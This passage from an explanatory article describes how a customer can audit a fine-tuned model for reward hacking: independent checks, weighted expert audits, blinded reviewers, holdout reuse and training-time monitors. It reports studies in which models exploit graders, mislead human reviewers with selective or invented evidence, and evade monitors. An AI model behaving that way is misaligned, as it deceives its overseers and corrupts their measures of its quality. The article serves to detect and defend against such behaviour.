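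*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to score a mathematics model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from a small, specially trained verifier rose well above GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o is far from a perfect judge, and a model in Su's experiment learned to exploit it, but it was still useful here because the mathematics model had not trained against it.

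If the check misses the same trick as the grader, *b* is no larger than *a* and the rejection rate won't rise. The rate can also rise when the model hasn't learned a trick, for instance because it now answers questions that the judge gets wrong. A rise is therefore a reason to have an expert read some of the rejected answers, while a flat rate is reassuring only about errors the check can catch. The check also loses its value if the customer keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

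The table matches each component that the grader and an acceptance check may share with the checks that replace it.

| Shared component | Checks that replace it | What they can still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code or tests | Second grader written from the requirement; renamed tasks for rules and programs | Errors that any author finds hard to foresee | Staff time to write cases |
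| Reference answers | Fresh answers worked out from the source; impossible tasks | Outdated sources and mistakes that the solvers share | Extra model calls and expert time on disagreements |
| Judge model | Judge from another family | Faults the rubric omits | One judge call per answer |
| Rubric | Comparison with the untuned model without the rubric; second grader | Faults that also appeal to the new judge | Two judge calls per pair, or staff time |
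| Authors' assumptions | New authors; deliberate attempts to fool the grader | Assumptions common to the whole company | An afternoon or more of staff time |
| Hints and fixed patterns in the questions | Edits that should or should not change the answer | Patterns nobody thinks to change | New answers from the model |
| Checkpoints chosen by the grader | Any of these checks, run on every saved checkpoint | Better checkpoints that the service has already deleted | The same check, repeated for each checkpoint |

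## Expert audits and how to keep them independent

Automated checks can show that a tuned model has probably learned a trick. To find out how many of its accepted answers are wrong, the customer needs an audit, in which someone who knows the task judges a sample of answers without relying on the grader. Audits are slow and expensive, and an audit stops being independent once the customer uses its results to shape the model.

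### Drawing the sample

The audit sample should come from answers the grader accepted on questions not used in training. Software should pick the answers at random. If the training team picks them, the error rate in the sample may be very different from the rate in the other accepted answers.

A random audit can select some answers with a higher probability than others. Errors that training introduced are most likely on questions that the untuned model failed and the tuned model passes. By the end of training, the weaker judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested gave most of its new credit to answers that did not deserve it. It therefore makes sense to audit more of these newly passing answers, as long as the customer corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

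Suppose the insurer runs both models on 1,000 new questions. The grader accepts 920 of the tuned model's answers, including 250 on questions where it rejected the untuned model's answer. A lawyer audits 100 answers from each group.

| Accepted answers of the tuned model | Total | Audited | Wrong in the audit | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model failed the question | 250 | 100 | 44 | 110 |
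| Untuned model also passed | 670 | 100 | 4 | 27 |
| All | 920 | 200 | 48 | 137 |

Auditors found errors in 24 percent of the answers they checked, but an estimated 137 of all 920 accepted answers, or 15 percent, contain errors. Scaling up each group separately gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be sampled. Moya and colleagues recommend the same weighting for audits during training. They note that the estimate excludes answers with no chance of selection, and that answers with a very small chance get such large weights that the estimate becomes noisy.

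### What a clean audit proves

If a fraction *e* of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* for small *e*,

*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an audit of 60 answers finds no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be 5 percent. If an audit of 300 finds none, it could still be 1 percent, but the larger audit takes five times as much of the lawyer's time. A shop whose assistant gives 10,000 accepted answers a week could find no errors in an audit of 60 and still send out 500 wrong ones a week.

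The rule applies to a simple random sample in which the reviewer recognises every error. It does not cover later answers if the questions or the model change.

### A gain of 22 points that shrinks to 10

Suppose the insurer reports that tuning raised the model's pass rate from 70 to 92 percent. The lawyer then audits 200 randomly chosen passes from each model.

| | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
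| Answers the grader accepts | 70% | 92% |
| Wrong answers among 200 audited passes | 6 (3%) | 30 (15%) |
| Correct answers | 0.70 × 0.97 = 68% | 0.92 × 0.85 = 78% |

The real gain is about 10 points, less than half of what the insurer reported. Because of chance in the audit, the tuned model's error rate among accepted answers could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent. Allowing for chance in both audits, the gain is roughly 5 to 15 points. The model has probably improved, but the insurer needs more audits to say by how much.

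This calculation assumes that the grader rejects no correct answers. If it rejects some, the table understates both models' accuracy, usually the untuned model's more, because the grader rejected more of its answers. If a tenth of each model's rejected answers were correct, the untuned model would gain 3 points and the tuned model 0.8, which would cut the improvement from 10 points to about 8. Part of the apparent improvement would then come from the model learning to phrase correct answers in a form the grader accepts. The lawyer can test the assumption by reading a few dozen rejected answers from each model.

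### Correcting a large score with a small audit

The grader can score 10,000 answers in the time a lawyer needs for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a large set of cheap, unreliable scores with a small set of trusted ones. For an average, the estimate is

(average grader score on all *N* answers) − (average of the grader's score minus the expert's verdict on *n* audited answers).

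The subtracted term measures how far the grader overrates the model. The audit now has to be a random sample of all answers, including rejected ones, so the method no longer needs the assumption that the grader never rejects a correct answer.

Suppose the grader accepts 92 percent of the tuned model's 10,000 answers. In a random 200, the lawyer finds 28 wrong answers that the grader accepted and no correct ones that it rejected. The grader therefore overrates the model by 28/200, or 14 points, and the estimate is 92 − 14 = 78 percent. The 95 percent interval is

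estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / *n* + variance of the grader's scores / *N*),

which here is about 4.8 points either way. Using the lawyer's 200 verdicts alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 5.7 points, and the lawyer would have to read about 280 answers to match the combined method. For the untuned model, whose accepted answers are nearly all correct, the grader cuts the margin much further, from about 6.5 points to 2. The less a model exploits the grader, the more expert time the grader can save.

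The method makes no assumption about how good the grader is, but Angelopoulos and colleagues require that the audited labels not be used to build it. If the insurer used the lawyer's 200 verdicts to repair the grader, the grader would agree with the lawyer more closely on those answers than on others, and the correction would be too small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that tools built around model judges rarely separate the data for adjusting a judge from the data for validating it. Arawjo also warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo's software does not report statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, because the correction is unreliable with so few.

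The audited answers must also come from the model under test. It is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once, on the untuned model, and reuse them. In the insurer's case, the grader rejects 93.5 percent of the untuned model's wrong answers and accepts all its correct ones. A standard correction for known error rates is

true success = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

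where sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Putting in the tuned model's pass rate of 92 percent gives 91 percent, when the true figure is 78. The corrected gain would be 23.5 points, even further from the truth than the uncorrected 22. The grader now rejects only about 37 percent of the tuned model's wrong answers, because training has favoured the ones it accepts.

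Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same judge error rates to two models can reverse their ranking as well as exaggerate the difference between them. On one set of exam questions, the shared correction put the less accurate model ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie. Neither model had trained against the judge, so a judge's error rates can differ between models even without reward hacking. Fiedler recommends measuring these rates separately for each model before comparing the models.

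### Reviewers who cannot see the score

The people who wrote the grader should not serve as reviewers, since they would bring the same assumptions to the audit. Reviewers also need the original sources. For instance, a lawyer cannot tell whether "two months" is a correct notice period without the framework agreement. For the shop's refund assistant, the reviewer needs the current policy and the payment records.

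Customers should hide the grader's score and the model's name from reviewers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that asking experts to confirm or correct an AI's verdict anchors them to it and leads to rubber-stamping. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, including some verdicts with planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct verdicts. Some of the errors may have been hard to spot anyway, so the study does not show how many more the experts would have caught if they had judged the videos before seeing the verdicts.

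Medicine offers more direct evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefits when the outcome was a matter of judgment, but that the effect was negligible when subjective and objective outcomes were pooled. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also concludes that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, with moderate certainty for comparisons within the same trial. If this carries over to audits, hiding the score matters more for questions of judgment, such as "Is this explanation adequate?", than for factual ones, such as "Does the contract say 60 days?"

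*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a procedure that a customer could copy. Two annotators who had no part in the experiments independently scored 180 answers, each in a different random order, and marked the passage that supported each score. They could not see which model had written an answer or how the automated judges had scored it. An adjudicator who also lacked this information settled the 17 cases in which their scores differed by at least three points out of ten. The adjudicator was one of the study's authors, but a customer would do better to choose someone outside the training team.

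An audit that uses a language model as an assistant reviewer still needs to hide scores from the model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that most of the eight models it tested shifted their verdicts when an earlier score appeared in the prompt.

### When the reviewer shares the blind spot

A reviewer can be independent of the grader and still accept the same errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A hurried human reviewer might also have passed some of the padded answers that GPT-4o misjudged in Su's experiment.

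Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then judged the answers, with three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a program. The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people approved their answers more often. On the story questions, reviewers accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent after training with a reward built for that task. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

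A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training. They report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared.

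Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on approval can give models an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design. Even if that was deliberate, the original result is weak evidence about well-built training. It is more relevant to a customer whose grader cannot see the source documents, such as a judge that scores the insurer's answers without the contracts.

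Reviewers may also check a model's answers less carefully if it has been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human ones, more persuasive. Being right gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave AI ones. A lawyer who has just read forty good answers from the tuned model might therefore trust the next one too much.

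The customer can estimate how many errors the reviewers miss by secretly adding known wrong answers to the audit. If the reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and reject no correct answers, they are missing about a quarter. The 30 errors they found among 200 passes then suggest a true number near 40, or 20 percent instead of 15. The test is fair only if the planted errors are as convincing as the model's own, so the best source is earlier audits of tuned models.

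### How a check loses its independence

Customers usually reuse an audit, and the mildest form of reuse is choosing a checkpoint by its audit score. If ten checkpoints each answer correctly 80 percent of the time, and each is tested on 300 questions, chance alone typically moves each score by about 2.3 points. If those chance errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 3.6 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they make many of the same mistakes.

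Selecting a checkpoint by an audit is still far better than selecting it by the grader. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the reviewers' score peaked much earlier. The customer then needs new audited answers to report how good the chosen checkpoint is.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this kind of repeated use in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An analyst who checks a held-out score, changes the model and checks again gradually fits the model to those particular examples. In one simulation, the labels were random, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data, but a standard procedure that kept consulting the held-out set produced a model that scored above 60 percent on it. Their remedy compares the training and held-out scores, reveals the held-out score only when the two clearly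 differ, and adds random noise, so the analyst learns less from each check.

Reusing a held-out test set has often done little harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred contests on the data-science site Kaggle. Contestants could check their models repeatedly against a public test set, while a separate set, used once, decided the winner. In most classification contests the two scores were close. This is reassuring for a customer who uses a held-out set to choose among a few checkpoints. But both sets in a contest used the same scoring rule, so comparing them could not show whether that rule accepted wrong answers.

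Each time the insurer repairs the grader after a failed audit, the audit becomes less independent. Suppose the lawyer finds 30 errors, and the insurer adds a rule to the grader for each kind of error and trains again. If the new model makes none of those errors on the same 200 questions, the repairs have worked on those questions. But the new model may now make different errors that don't show up on them, so the insurer needs new questions to measure its overall error rate.

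Even fresh audits become less convincing if the customer repeats them until one succeeds. Suppose the insurer will deploy any model with at most three errors in 60 audited passes. A model whose true error rate is 10 percent has a 14 percent chance of meeting that standard. If the insurer trains five such models and audits each on new answers, the chance that at least one meets it is 52 percent. To guard against this, the insurer can set the number of attempts in advance and require stronger evidence from each. To show an error rate below 5 percent with an audit that finds no errors, the insurer needs about 60 answers for a single attempt, or about 90 for each of five attempts.

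Adding the check to the reward damages the check's independence most. A Kaggle contestant might consult the public score a few hundred times, whereas a training job can compute its reward 512 times in one step. If the insurer trains a second judge on the lawyer's verdicts and adds it to the grader, the model can learn to exploit that judge too.

### Audits spent on training

Audits can improve training a lot, and reserving them all for acceptance gives up that benefit. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, ordinary training produced a model that was right 2.2 percent of the time. When they audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2 percent of the final answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 percent were correct.

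Their method works in three steps:

1. An audit labels some accepted answers as correct or wrong.
2. The software calculates which change to the model's weights would make the audited errors less likely.
3. It removes any part of that change that would speed up or slow down the growth in the acceptance rate.

If the acceptance rate keeps growing as before while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must be replacing them. This again assumes that the grader rejects no correct answers. Without the third step, the correction might suppress correct answers along with the errors, since both depend on the same weights.

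The run sampled only 320 answers, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones meant at most about 80 judgments. That is little work, but the model had one known trick to unlearn, and the audit labels contained no mistakes. A customer's model might have several tricks, some too rare for a small audit to find. The method also needs control over the weight updates, which customers of a closed model do not have. They can still use audits to correct reference answers and repair the grader between training runs.

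Developers can also use an automated monitor during training to flag suspected reward hacking, and penalise the answers it flags. Studies have found both large reductions in hacking and models that learned to hack in ways the monitor did not detect. The second outcome is especially problematic for acceptance checks that rely on the monitor, because it would not flag the remaining hacking.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged. Their method adds two small sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged answers update only one set, while other answers update both. Before deployment, the developers delete the set that learned from the flagged answers. Since the monitor does not affect the reward, evading it does not increase the model's reward.

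In Ward and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of the answers still contained hacking after penalties, and the monitor detected none of it. With gradient routing, the rate fell nearly to zero, and the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In some other tests, gradient routing reduced performance on the real task. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, so the study does not show how often a customer would meet this problem. Like the audit correction, gradient routing requires access to the weights.

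An insurer with enough of a lawyer's time for 400 judgments therefore has to divide them. One reasonable plan is to draw 400 questions at random before training and lock 200 of them away. The insurer can use the lawyer's verdicts on answers to the other 200 to repair the grader, correct the references and choose a checkpoint. The lawyer then judges the finished model's answers to the locked questions, which estimates its error rate to within about five points if that rate is near 15 percent. If the first audits find many errors, more judgments for repairs may be worthwhile, but they should not come from the locked set. The insurer cannot certify a model with labels that helped to train it, since the model may do well on them only because it was trained with them. If the final audit fails and the insurer trains again in response, it needs another locked set.

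### Independent validation in banking and software

Banks and makers of safety-critical software have long had rules about who may approve a model or program. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that validators should generally be people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed their work critically. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority made independent validation one of the five principles in its 2023 statement on model risk, SS1/23.

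Software standards are more specific about the work itself. DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer to do many of the checks on the most critical programs. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. In its 2012 edition, technical independence means that reviewers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools where they can. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they must first test whether it could hide errors. Such standards change, so a company bound by one has to check the edition in force.

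These rules guard against different failures. The banking guidance mainly addresses incentives, such as a developer's wish to see the model approved. If the insurer's risk department decided whether to approve the tuned model by rerunning the training grader on new contracts, the test would still depend on that grader, even though the reviewers were independent. IEEE 1012's rule on shared tools covers this case, since it would require the department to test the grader before relying on its scores.
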